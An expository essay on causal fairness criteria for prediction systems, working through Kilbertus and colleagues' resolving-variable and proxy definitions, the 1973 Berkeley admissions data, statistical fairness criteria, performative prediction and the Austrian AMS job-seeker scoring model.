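# Causal fairness as a condition on mediated paths, and whether it survives the deployment of a prediction system

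## Causal graphs, fairness criteria and predictions that change their subject

Causal fairness is a way to judge whether a prediction system discriminates. Most fairness tests compare groups, checking whether a system gives men and women similar scores or makes similar mistakes about both. Someone applying a causal test instead asks how a person's gender, race or religion influences the score, and accepts some routes of influence but not others. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) proposed one such test in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. Zezulka and Genin (2024) remarked in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* that deploying the system does not affect a test of this kind, as long as the causal structure leading up to the prediction stays the same.

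### An employment service and its graph

A public employment service registers people who have just lost their jobs and wants to identify early those who will become long-term unemployed. It has features X for each person, such as education and employment history, and knows the person's gender, the sensitive attribute A. A model uses X and A to compute a prediction R, the risk of long-term unemployment. A caseworker then makes a decision D, for example to assign a training course. The outcome Y is whether the person actually becomes long-term unemployed.

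Zezulka and Genin use Swiss records from 2003 on roughly 100,000 people, in which 43.6% of the women and 39.7% of the men became long-term unemployed. Employment services can make opposite decisions based on the same R. As of 2024, by their account, the Flemish service used its scores to contact the people at highest risk first, while the Austrian service planned to concentrate its support on people with middling prospects and offer little to those with very good or very bad ones.

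A causal graph is a diagram without cycles in which each node is a variable and each arrow points from a direct cause to its effect. The graph for the employment service has an arrow A → X because gender influences employment history (through time spent caring for children, for example), an arrow X → R because the model computes the score from the features, and an arrow D → Y because training affects the chance of finding work. Variables that cause R, directly or through others, are upstream of it, and variables that R causes are downstream.

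A directed path is a sequence of distinct nodes, each with an arrow to the next, such as A → X → R. Here X is a mediator because it lies between a cause and its effect. A set of variables blocks a directed path if at least one of them lies on the path between its two ends. X therefore blocks A → X → R, but nothing can block the single arrow A → R, which has no nodes between its ends. Influence may still travel along a path that is blocked in this sense.

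Behind each arrow there is a structural equation, which gives a variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. In the simplest case,

X = αA + N, R = λX,

where X is years of work experience, A is 1 for women and 0 for men, and N collects everything else that affects experience. If α = −2, women have on average two years less. The function that produces a variable, with its coefficients and its noise, is that variable's mechanism. The qualitative structure of the graph is just the list of arrows. If α moves from −2 to −1, the mechanism of X has changed and the qualitative structure has not. If α moves to 0, the arrow A → X is gone.

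A set of structural equations fixes a single joint distribution, because given the noise, one can compute each variable in turn, starting with those that have no causes. But as Kilbertus and colleagues point out, sets of equations whose graphs have different arrows can usually produce the same distribution. Records of who got which score and who found work may therefore not be enough to determine which graph is correct.

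The graph matters because observing a value differs from setting it. In an invented example, half of the service's clients have a long gap in their employment history. Without training, 60% of these people and 20% of the others stay unemployed, and training lowers both figures by ten percentage points. Caseworkers send 80% of the people with a gap to training, but only 20% of the rest. Long-term unemployment is then 42% among the trained and 28% among the untrained, so an observer may conclude that training does harm. Yet the rate would be 30% if the service sent everybody to training and 40% if it sent nobody.

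The do-operator expresses this difference. P(Y | D = 1) is the distribution of Y among people who happened to receive training. P(Y | do(D = 1)) is the distribution of Y when someone sets D to 1 for everyone. This intervention replaces the equation for D with D = 1, deletes every arrow into D, and leaves the other equations unchanged.

### Berkeley, 1973

The standard example of why paths matter comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the autumn of 1973, 12,763 people applied to its 101 departments. As Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, report, the university admitted about 44.2% of the 8,442 men and 34.6% of the 4,321 women. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues looked into the gap and published their analysis in 1975. (Retellings often add that somebody sued the university. The author of *Simpson's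 Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) went looking for the court's opinion and concluded that there had been no such case.)

Departments made the decisions, so Bickel and his colleagues compared men's and women's admission rates within each department, and the gap disappeared. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments, which received more than a third of all applications.

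| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments but at a much lower rate overall, because the two sexes applied to different departments. About 51% of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, compared with only 7% of the women. The other 93% of women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Freedman and colleagues calculate that if men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions, the overall admission rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women, which eliminates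 the original fifteen-point gap in men's favour. Nearly all of the remaining four-point difference comes from department A, to which 108 women applied, so it is weak evidence that admissions favoured women.

Bickel and his colleagues concluded that the admissions committees did not systematically discriminate, and attributed the overall disparity to social pressures that steer women towards crowded fields. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later described the case with a causal graph in which A is gender, X is the choice of department and R is the admission decision. In this graph, gender can affect the decision through the choice of department (A → X → R) or directly (A → R). The charge against the committees concerns the direct effect. To isolate it, Pearl would set the department rather than observe it. If the committees do not discriminate, P(R | do(A = a), do(X = x)) should be the same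 for women and men in every department x. He also described a hypothetical experiment in which the women keep their preferred departments and change only the sex stated on the application form.

Comparing men and women within departments, as Bickel did, answers Pearl's question only if nothing unrecorded influences both the choice of department and the admission decision. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection in an exchange with Bickel, using the applicant's state of residence as his example. Suppose a department favours Californians, and the women who apply to it are more often Californian than the men. This can happen even if residence and gender are unrelated among applicants as a whole, because both affect where people apply. Residence then raises the women's admission rate, so equal rates for the two sexes may hide a penalty for being a woman.

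Bhadane and colleagues took up Kruskal's point half a century later. They allowed for a hidden common cause of department choice and admission, and derived inequalities that the admission figures must satisfy if the direct arrow is absent. The figures for the six largest departments satisfy them easily. None of a million simulated draws from the range of distributions compatible with the data violated the inequalities. This shows only that some model without direct discrimination fits the figures, and models with direct discrimination can fit them as well. They conclude that fairness at Berkeley is "undecidable" from the available data.

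Even if we knew whether gender affects admission directly, we would still have to decide whether a university may let it affect admission through department choice. That is a moral question, which we cannot answer from admission rates. Kilbertus and colleagues treat department choice in this example as a "resolving variable", meaning one that gender influences in a way they accept as non-discriminatory.

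### Three statistical criteria

Much of the literature on fair prediction doesn't use causal graphs. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, reduces the dozens of published statistical criteria to essentially three. Below, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and a vertical bar means "given".

Demographic parity, R ⊥ A, holds when the prediction has the same distribution in every group. If the employment service flags people as high-risk, it must flag the same share of women as of men. The original complaint about Berkeley was that admissions lacked this property.

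Separation, also called equalized odds, holds when the prediction has the same distribution in each group among people with the same outcome (R ⊥ A | Y). The model then flags the same share of women as of men among people who remain unemployed, and likewise among people who find work. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means equal error rates across groups.

Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | R, is separation with the prediction and the outcome swapped. Among people with the same score, equal shares of women and men become long-term unemployed, so a caseworker who knows the score would learn nothing more about the risk from the person's gender. A score has this property if it is calibrated in each group, which means that at every score, the share of women who become long-term unemployed equals the score, and so does the share of men. For example, 60% of women and 60% of men with a score of 0.6 become long-term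 unemployed.

These criteria conflict. In the Swiss data, a score calibrated in each group must average 0.436 for women and 0.397 for men, because a calibrated score's average equals the group's actual rate. The score therefore depends on gender, which violates demographic parity. Anyone who wants parity must miscalibrate the scores of at least one group. Kilbertus and colleagues note, citing earlier proofs, that an imperfect predictor cannot satisfy both separation and calibration unless the groups have the same outcome rate.

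All three criteria are properties of the joint distribution of A, R and Y, so anyone with enough records can check them, which is their great practical advantage over causal criteria. But they do not distinguish between paths. Berkeley's gap of nearly ten points violates demographic parity to the same degree whether it arose because committees marked women down or because women chose departments that were harder to get into.

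### Predictions that alter what they predict

*Classification* makes explicit an assumption in the usual mathematics of prediction: the population is a fixed distribution over features and outcomes, so nothing anyone does with a prediction can influence Y. In practice, people make predictions to act on them. A school may offer help to a pupil who is predicted to drop out, and the pupil may then stay.

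Performative prediction is the study of cases in which this assumption fails. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, credit its formal framework to Perdomo and colleagues (2020). They trace the underlying concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described. The framework's central device is the distribution map, which gives, for each setting θ of a model's parameters, the distribution P_θ(X, Y) of features and outcomes that results from deploying that model. In ordinary machine learning theory, this map is constant. A performative effect is a change in the population or its outcomes that comes from using the prediction. A recession that puts people out of work after the launch of a risk score is not a performative effect, no matter how much it reduces the score's accuracy.

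Predictions can change both outcomes and features, and it helps to distinguish the two effects. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a bank that scores loan applicants for their risk of default. The bank may charge people with high scores more interest, which makes their loans harder to repay, so the score itself makes default more likely. Applicants may also learn what the bank looks at and change their payment patterns in response.

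The higher interest rate affects the outcome after the decision. When this is the only effect, the distribution of the features P(X) stays the same but the conditional distribution P(Y | X) changes, which researchers call outcome performativity. Such effects can be the purpose of a system, as when an employment service trains people at high risk of unemployment to prevent the outcome it predicts. If a service instead withholds training from people with poor prospects, it may make its predictions come true.

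The changed payment patterns are an effect on the features themselves. In the standard model of this behaviour, strategic classification, each person chooses new features to maximise the benefit of a better score minus the effort or expense of the change, and the change does not affect the outcome Y. Some features, such as date of birth, cannot be changed. Unemployed people might similarly take a short job to improve their score. Any performative effect that changes the inputs to later predictions is called feedback, whether or not it involves strategy. For example, long-term unemployment is an outcome today and part of a person's employment history the next time they register.

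The two kinds of effect lie on opposite sides of the prediction R in the causal graph. Zezulka and Genin draw the employment service before and after deployment. Before deployment, the model exists but caseworkers do not use it, so there is no arrow from R to D. Deployment adds that arrow by design, creating the path R → D → Y downstream of the prediction. Feedback instead affects the features upstream of R, from which the model will compute its next scores. Because a causal graph cannot contain cycles, one has to draw feedback over time, with an arrow from this year's prediction or outcome to next year's X.

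A service that vets its model in advance has only records from before deployment. It therefore applies any fairness criterion, statistical or causal, to a population and a causal graph that deployment will change. A model that passes may no longer meet the same criterion once caseworkers begin to act on its scores.

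## Resolving variables and proxies: the criterion of Kilbertus and colleagues

Whether deployment can make a fair model unfair depends on which condition the model had to meet to count as fair. Kilbertus and colleagues give two definitions of discrimination, one based on resolving variables, through which the sensitive attribute's influence is acceptable, and one based on proxies, through which it is not. Both definitions concern which paths exist in the causal graph. But their methods for building predictors that avoid each kind of discrimination adjust coefficients until the influences along different paths add up to zero, and a model can meet that zero-sum condition while still failing the path-based definition.

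### Two labels and two starting points

Department choice at Berkeley is one example of a resolving variable. Kilbertus restates the 2017 paper in his doctoral thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), and gives language skills as another example. An employer may not reject applicants for their country of origin, but may still require a language that people from some countries are more likely to speak.

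**Definition 1.** A variable V exhibits unresolved discrimination if there is a directed path from A to V that no resolving variable blocks, and V is not itself resolving.

V can be a feature or the prediction R. If a feature exhibits unresolved discrimination, so does any R that takes it as an input, because the unblocked path continues through the feature to R. The straightforward way to meet the criterion is therefore to train the model only on features that don't exhibit unresolved discrimination.

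A proxy is a variable that A influences and that we think should not affect the prediction. A person's name is the usual example.

**Definition 2.** A variable V exhibits potential proxy discrimination if a proxy blocks a directed path from A to V and V is not itself a proxy.

Nothing in the data marks a variable as resolving or as a proxy. Both are just descendants of A to which the user has given a role, as Tang and colleagues (2022) note in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*.

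The definitions start from opposite presumptions. The sceptic objects to every path from A to R unless a resolving variable justifies it, while from the benevolent viewpoint every path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, use a hiring example in which education is a resolving variable and an applicant's hobby is a proxy for gender. The table adds preferred working hours, which are labelled neither as a resolving variable nor as a proxy. It also adds an arrow from hobby to education, to cover an applicant whose tinkering with engines led to an engineering degree.

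| Path from gender to the hiring score | Sceptic | Benevolent viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| gender → education → R | acceptable | acceptable |
| gender → hobby → R | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| gender → working hours → R | unacceptable | acceptable |
| gender → R | unacceptable | acceptable |
| gender → hobby → education → R | acceptable | unacceptable |

The benevolent viewpoint is usually more permissive than the sceptic's, but on the last path the sceptic accepts the influence of gender because education is a resolving variable, while the path is still discriminatory under the benevolent viewpoint because the hobby is a proxy. The benevolent viewpoint also allows a direct arrow from gender to the score, which may seem odd. However, Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish gender as a concept from what an employer can record about it. The box an applicant ticks on a form is an imperfect measurement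 of gender, and one can label it a proxy.

Kilbertus and colleagues had a second reason for introducing proxies. Defining a causal effect requires saying what it would mean to change the cause, which is difficult for gender or race. If an employer rejects a pregnant woman, Kilbertus asks in the thesis, should we compare her with someone born male, or with the same person perceived as male during the hiring procedure? Changing a name is much easier. In an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), which the thesis cites, applications with typically White-sounding names received considerably more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. Such an experiment does not measure any discrimination that applicants suffered earlier in life.

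The third definition makes use of this. The P before the bracket is a probability and the P inside it is the proxy.

**Definition 3.** A predictor R exhibits no proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′.

If we gave everybody the same name, in other words, it would make no difference to the distribution of scores which name we picked.

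All this assumes that a proxy is downstream of the attribute it stands for. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, objects that it need not be. An employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs could ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts, a practice Tschantz attributes to Walmart. Good health causes both willingness to gather carts and low healthcare costs, but neither causes the other. No directed path connects them, so Definition 2 does not apply to what looks like a clear case of using a proxy.

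### Causal versions of parity and separation

If there are no resolving variables, Definition 1 rules out every directed path from A to R. Kilbertus and colleagues describe this as a causal analogue of demographic parity, but the two are not equivalent. Suppose A is religion, and the region where people grew up influences both their religion and their distance from available jobs. A score based on distance then differs between religious groups and so violates demographic parity, even though religion has no influence on the score.

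Parity can also hold when a causal criterion fails. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) argues this for counterfactual fairness, a related criterion which requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if their sensitive attribute had been different. For any predictor that satisfies parity, one can choose a causal model that fits the data and makes the predictor counterfactually unfair.

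Under stronger assumptions, a causal fairness criterion can match a statistical one. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, consider a model that predicts reoffending from police records, in a world where race affects whether a crime is reported and prosecuted but not whether someone commits it. They prove that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity coincide in that world, assuming, among other things, that no causal effects exactly cancel each other out.

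If the outcome Y is the only resolving variable, A may influence R only through Y, which is the causal analogue of separation. This condition makes sense when Y comes before the features, as when a patient's disease causes the symptoms that a model uses to diagnose it. In the employment service's graph, Y comes after R and so cannot block any path from A to R. The sceptic would therefore still object to every path even if Y were labelled as resolving.

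### One distribution, two verdicts

The paper's first theorem is that no statistical criterion can determine in general whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, even if we know which variables are resolving. The theorem covers both the best possible predictor of Y and the best one that satisfies separation. The proof reuses two models from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which used them to show that very different situations can produce identical data.

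Both models fit a lender who wants to predict whether applicants will repay. A is race, coded as 1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y is 1 for people who repay and −1 for those who do not. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

In the wealth model, race influences wealth X₁, and wealth alone determines the chance of repayment:

- X₁ comes from a normal distribution with variance 1. Its mean is A + 1 with probability σ(2A), and A − 1 otherwise.
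- Y = 1 with probability σ(2X₁).
- X₂ = X₁ − A.

In the profiling model, race influences repayment directly, and X₂ is a record of financial activity that reflects whether the person is someone who repays:

- Y = 1 with probability σ(2A).
- X₂ = Y + noise, where the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.
- X₁ = A + X₂.

The two models give the same joint distribution. In the profiling model, X₁ equals A + Y + noise, and Y is 1 with probability σ(2A). The mean of X₁ is therefore A + 1 with that probability and A − 1 otherwise, as in the wealth model. The probability of repayment given A and X₁ is also the same. In the wealth model it is σ(2X₁). In the profiling model, race contributes 2A to the log-odds of repayment and the financial record contributes 2X₂, which add up to 2X₁, so the probability is again σ(2X₁). Finally, X₂ = X₁ − A in both models. An applicant with X₂ = 0.5 therefore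 repays with a probability of 95% if A = 1 and 27% if A = −1, whichever model is true.

The best score is also the same in both models, X₁ = A + X₂. But suppose we accept wealth, and therefore X₁, as a resolving variable. In the wealth model, the predictor needs only X₁, which blocks the path A → X₁ → R, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In the profiling model, the predictor uses race and the financial record, which creates the paths A → R and A → Y → X₂ → R. X₁ is on neither path, so there is unresolved discrimination.

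The two models have the same joint distribution, so any statistical criterion must give the same result for both. For at least one of the models, that result disagrees with Definition 1.

The verdict on the profiling model depends on the predictor taking A and X₂ as separate inputs. If the lender stored their sum in a column named X₁ and trained on that column, every path would pass through a variable labeled "resolving", and exactly the same scores would not count as discriminatory under Definition 1. Only what a variable measures can justify the label, and in the profiling model X₁ is a financial record with a bonus or penalty for race, not wealth.

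For predictors that satisfy separation, the best score in both models is X₂. Kilbertus and colleagues call this part of the proof immediate, but it requires treating Y, rather than X₁, as the resolving variable. If X₁ is the only resolving variable, the score exhibits unresolved discrimination in both models. If Y is the resolving variable instead, only the wealth model's score does, because Y blocks the profiling model's only path from A to R, A → Y → X₂ → R, but not the wealth model's path A → X₂ → R. In the wealth model, the score is wealth minus an adjustment for race, which Hardt, Price and Srebro describe as a form of "corrective discrimination".

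The two models can only match because both violate an assumption called faithfulness. A distribution is faithful to a graph if its only independences are those that follow from the graph's arrows. The profiling model has an arrow from race to repayment, yet the two are independent given X₁ because X₁ contains A with a coefficient of exactly 1. If X₁ were 2A + X₂, the log-odds of repayment would be 2X₁ − 2A, so repayment would depend on race even given X₁. By a similar coincidence, A and X₂ are independent given Y in the wealth model, despite the arrow from A to X₂.

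If faithfulness held, an analyst could use the independences in the data to tell these two models apart, because their graphs imply different independences. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that violations of faithfulness arise naturally when people design predictors, so the theorem does not depend on a freak case. Their own methods bear this out.

Data can still provide evidence against a predictor. Bhadane and colleagues analyse the Berkeley graph, assuming that department choice and admission have no hidden common cause. They show that the absence of an arrow from gender to admission is a stricter condition than equal admission rates within departments, yet both conditions allow the same observational distributions. Unequal rates would therefore show that the arrow exists, given enough applicants to rule out chance. The arrow could also exist when rates are equal, for example if gender helps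 some applicants to a department and hurts just as many others.

### Cancelling the influence of a proxy

If no directed path leads from the proxy to any feature, it is enough to leave the proxy out of the model. Otherwise its influence arrives through the features anyway. Kilbertus and colleagues work through a linear example:

P = α_P A + N_P, X = α_X A + βP + N_X, R = λ_P P + λ_X X.

Suppose A is 1 for members of an ethnic minority, P is 1 for people with foreign-sounding names, and X is the number of months a person has worked in the past two years. Employers are less likely to call back people with such names, which costs them three months of work on average, so β = −3. (A yes-or-no proxy does not quite fit the equation for P, but the method does not rely on that equation.)

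The first step is the intervention do(P = p). Substituting the equation for X into the one for R then gives

R = (λ_P + λ_X β)p + λ_X(α_X A + N_X).

The name affects the score directly through λ_P and indirectly through λ_X β. Definition 3 requires the score's distribution not to depend on p, so the two must sum to zero, which means λ_P = −λ_X β. The predictor becomes

R = λ_X(X − βP),

and the developer can choose λ_X to fit the data as well as possible. In the example this is λ_X(X + 3P), so the model credits everyone who has a foreign-sounding name with three extra months of work. Minority status still influences the score through α_X, which the benevolent viewpoint allows.

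Kilbertus and colleagues also define an individual version of the criterion, which compares people with the same features. It requires P(R | do(P = p), X = x) to be the same for all p. In this example it conflicts with Definition 3. When X is fixed at x, the score is λ_P p + λ_X x, which is independent of the name only if λ_P = 0. The individual version therefore requires the developer to ignore names, while Definition 3 requires the developer to correct for them. If names affect months worked and the model uses months worked, no predictor of this form can satisfy both. The two criteria differ on whether two people who have each worked twelve months should get the same score when one of them had to overcome employers' reactions to their name.

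The correction requires knowing β. If A influences both X and P, β can't be estimated by comparing the average X of people with and without foreign-sounding names, or more generally by regressing X on P and keeping the residual. Suppose half the clients belong to the minority, 80% of the minority and 20% of the others have foreign-sounding names, and minority status reduces time worked by two months for reasons unrelated to names (α_X = −2). People with foreign-sounding names will then have worked 3 + 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 4.2 months less than the rest. A model that adds 4.2 months to their X overcorrects, and changing someone's name to a foreign-sounding one would affect their score as much as an extra 1.2 months of work.

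The developer should subtract the average of X under do(P = p), not its average among people who happen to have P = p. Kilbertus and colleagues show in their second theorem that this avoids proxy discrimination whenever the effect of P on X is linear and additive. In the example, the two averages are equal only if one of the arrows A → P and A → X is missing. If the service has recorded A, and A is the only common cause of P and X, it can recover β by regressing X on both P and A. Otherwise it faces the general problem of estimating a causal effect from observational data, which Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge is hard.

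The method also requires the proxy's influence to take a form that the model can undo. A model can subtract an additive term or divide by a multiplicative one. But Kilbertus writes in the thesis that if the proxy enters through an expression like sin(e^(X₁P)), it is unclear how giving the model access to P would help to neutralise its influence.

### Removing influence that no variable resolves

The method for unresolved discrimination starts from the same linear equations, with a resolving variable E in place of the proxy:

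E = α_E A + N_E, X = α_X A + βE + N_X, R = λ_E E + λ_X X.

Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, E years of education, and X years of work experience. If α_X = −2, women have on average two years less experience than equally educated men. The sceptic accepts any influence of gender that passes through education and objects to the rest.

Kilbertus and colleagues first cut the link between gender and education by replacing E with a random draw η from the distribution of education in the whole population. The score is then

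R = (λ_E + λ_X β)η + λ_X α_X A + λ_X N_X.

Any remaining dependence on A is unresolved, so the term λ_X α_X A must be removed. If the model does not have gender as an input, the only way to do this in the example is to set λ_X = 0 and ignore experience. The paper points out that this also removes the path A → E → X → R, which the sceptic did not object to. In the linear case, a larger λ_E can make up for the lost influence of education through experience. But the model cannot recover N_X, the differences in experience that have nothing to do with gender or education, and these may be what makes experience useful for prediction.

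If the model does have gender as an input, it can include a term λ_A A with λ_A = −λ_X α_X. This gives

R = λ_E E + λ_X(X − α_X A),

which in the example is λ_E E + λ_X(X + 2A). The model adds two years to every woman's experience. Substituting for X shows that the score equals (λ_E + λ_X β)E + λ_X N_X, so gender now makes a difference only through education, and the model keeps the useful part of X. The price is that it must treat men and women with identical records differently. A developer who withholds gender from the model in the name of fairness makes this correction impossible.

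### A cancelled path is still a path

The graph of the corrected predictor contains the path A → X → R, which no resolving variable blocks, and the arrow A → R, which the correction added. Under a literal reading of Definition 1, this predictor therefore exhibits unresolved discrimination, even though the paper's section on avoiding unresolved discrimination ends with it. The version without gender, R = λ_E E, does not exhibit unresolved discrimination, because its only path from A to R runs through education.

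For proxies, the paper explicitly distinguishes the existence of a path from the existence of an effect. The predictor λ_X(X − βP) still has the paths A → P → R and A → P → X → R. Because such paths may cancel, Kilbertus and colleagues call the discrimination in Definition 2 "potential". Definition 3 gives a version that a predictor can satisfy through cancellation. They provide no such counterpart to Definition 1. Their method actually enforces the requirement that the distribution of R not change when we intervene on A while drawing E at random. This criterion is reasonable, but it concerns the size of an effect rather than the existence of a path.

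In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) build a general theory on this distinction. A structural criterion concerns whether a causal mechanism links the attribute to the decision, while a measure quantifies the mechanism's effect. A suitable measure is zero whenever the mechanism is absent, but it can also be zero when the mechanism is present. In one of their examples, a startup is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. Half the applicants are young, so the average direct effect of gender is zero, even though the startup uses gender in every decision.

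Definition 3 has the same weakness, since it compares only distributions. A predictor could satisfy it even if a foreign-sounding name raised some people's scores and lowered others', as long as the overall distribution stayed the same. The linear method does more than the definition requires. Because p drops out of the equation for R, changing a person's name does not change that person's score.

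Tschantz describes Definition 3 as treating cancellation as absolving, and illustrates this with a model that computes P + X₁ in a population where X₁ always equals −P. The score is always zero, even though the model uses the proxy P. It is hard to see whom this harms. Exact cancellation removes the objection to discrimination if the objection is that it makes people worse off because of their gender or name. But if the objection is that certain information should play no role in a decision, cancellation makes things worse, because the model has to use that information to achieve it.

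The distinction also complicates comparisons with other criteria. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes the absence of unresolved discrimination as a weaker requirement than counterfactual fairness, since a predictor may satisfy it while gender changes people's scores through a resolving variable. But a counterfactually fair predictor can also fail Definition 1. If there are no resolving variables and X = αA + N, the score X − αA fails it, even though the score equals N and so would be the same if the person's gender were different.

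Cancellation works only if the model's correction matches the actual gap. If the gap in experience between equally educated men and women narrows from two years to one, a model that still adds two years gives women one year too many. The education-only model has no correction to update. Cancellation also violates faithfulness by design, because the developer chooses λ_A to create an independence that the graph's arrows do not imply. An auditor who assumed faithfulness would see that gender and the score are independent given education, and wrongly conclude that the model does not use gender.

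### What the paper takes for granted

Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes we can construct a valid causal graph. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi see this assumption as the limit on the criterion's use in practice. If the graph omits a single arrow from gender to a feature, a predictor that violates Definition 1 can appear to satisfy it. The correction methods also depend on the form of the equations and on the values of coefficients such as β and α_X. A later chapter of Kilbertus's thesis addresses part of this problem with tools for calculating how far a predictor could depart from counterfactual fairness if the assumed model omits hidden common causes, but these tools do not test for missing paths.

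The 2017 paper reports no experiments, so it provides no evidence on how much the methods reduce accuracy or how well they work with estimated coefficients. Its labels also apply to variables, not paths, so every path through a resolving variable counts as acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues concede that a more comprehensive treatment would judge each path separately, which they consider tedious in practice.

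Finally, they model the score R as a node without children, so no arrow leads from it to a decision or to anything that happens to the person afterwards. The developer chooses the equation for R, while the other equations in the graph describe how the world works.

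## Deciding which mediators are acceptable

Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable resolving if "we accept" the sensitive attribute's influence on it, but do not say who "we" are or what would justify accepting that influence. Two people can therefore agree on every arrow and coefficient in a graph and still disagree about whether the predictor discriminates.

Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, also define discrimination by causal paths, and they call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue". Their example is a physical fitness test. A construction firm may have good reason to test its applicants' fitness, but an accounting firm does not. The path gender → test result → hiring decision is the same at both firms, so deciding whether it is acceptable requires knowledge of the job and a judgement about what employers may demand.

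### Care obligations in the Austrian algorithm

The Austrian employment service, AMS, is a harder case. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) gives one of the formulas behind the service's planned scoring system. It predicts the chance that a newly unemployed person will work at least 90 days in the next seven months, so a high score here is favorable. Each characteristic adds to or subtracts from a total, which the function σ turns into a probability. Being a woman subtracts 0.14. Care obligations, such as looking after children, subtract another 0.15, but the documentation applies this variable only to women.

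One example is a young Austrian with only compulsory schooling who does production work, lives in a region with a good labour market, has no health problems, and has been employed for most of the past four years, with one short spell of unemployment. The formula gives a man with this record a 71.5% chance, whether or not he has care obligations. It gives a woman 68.6% if she has no care obligations and 65.2% if she does. The service's high-chance group starts above 66%, so only the woman with care obligations falls into the middle group.

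Since AMS planned to favour the middle group, the deduction might get this woman more help. A similar deduction could put someone with much poorer prospects in the low-chance group, so that they lose an expensive training course.

The chairman of AMS defended the women-only variable in *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter to the Austrian ombud for equal treatment. He wrote that the developers had run regressions and found that care obligations affected employment among unemployed women but not among unemployed men. Allhutter and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, report the service's wider defence that its model captures the "harsh reality" of the labour market. The Austrian Academy of Sciences quotes Johannes Kopf, a member of the AMS board, as making the stronger claim that the system takes reality into account but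 "logically it cannot discriminate itself".

Suppose AMS had dropped the separate deduction for being a woman, and gender could affect the score only through the care variable. The verdict on this model would then depend on the label, as follows.

| Label on the care variable | Sceptic | Benevolent viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| resolving | acceptable | acceptable |
| none | unacceptable | acceptable |
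| proxy | unacceptable | unacceptable |

The published formula makes a deduction for being a woman, which creates a direct arrow from gender to the score. The formula would therefore not satisfy the sceptic, whether or not care is labelled an acceptable mediator.

It also matters which variable is labelled resolving. Let C be whether a person actually has care obligations, and K the column in the model, which equals C for women and is always 0 for men. Gender (A) then affects the score (R) along two paths, A → C → K → R and A → K → R. Someone who accepts C as resolving has accepted only the first. The second exists because AMS chose to ignore men's obligations, and it would disappear if K recorded men's obligations too. If K itself counts as resolving, it blocks both paths, so the women-only rule becomes acceptable along with the effect of care obligations.

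One reason to accept C is that care obligations can limit the hours a person can work, which is relevant to finding a job. But the regression result has at least two explanations. Unemployed fathers may do less of the caring, so their obligations interfere less with work. Or employers may hold parenthood against mothers but not fathers, in which case the coefficient partly measures employers' discrimination. Only the first explanation supports labelling C acceptable, and a regression of employment on care obligations cannot separate the two.

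The "harsh reality" defence concerns accuracy. *Bias does not equal bias*, which uses the Austrian algorithm as a case study, defines "purely technical bias" as a systematic deviation of data from reality. An accurate model could be free of this bias. But if employers avoided people with foreign-sounding names, a deduction for such a name would be equally realistic, and few people would think that made it acceptable.

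The model may not have been very accurate either. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, tested it on data about young job seekers in Vienna and found that it misclassified more than 30% of them. AMS had claimed that at least 80% of its predictions were right for the high-chance group and 85% for the low-chance group. AMS's figures leave out the middle of the scale, where AMS itself says prediction is least reliable. Achterhold and colleagues also found that the model tended to misclassify women into the high-chance group, where they would receive less support. Removing the deductions would have raised women's scores and put even more of them in that group.

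### Labels from discrimination law

Courts and legislators regularly decide which grounds for a decision are acceptable, so they might be a source for the labels. Nabi and Shpitser quote a definition that Pearl had used before them, from a 1996 ruling by a US federal appeals court. The court said the question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race, sex or religion "and everything else had been the same". Nabi and Shpitser take this to mean comparing the decision a woman received with the decision she would have received as a man with the job-relevant characteristics she has as a woman.

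This isolates the direct arrow from gender to the decision and in effect treats all those characteristics as resolving. If they include care obligations, an employer who rejects all carers passes the test, even if nearly all of them are women.

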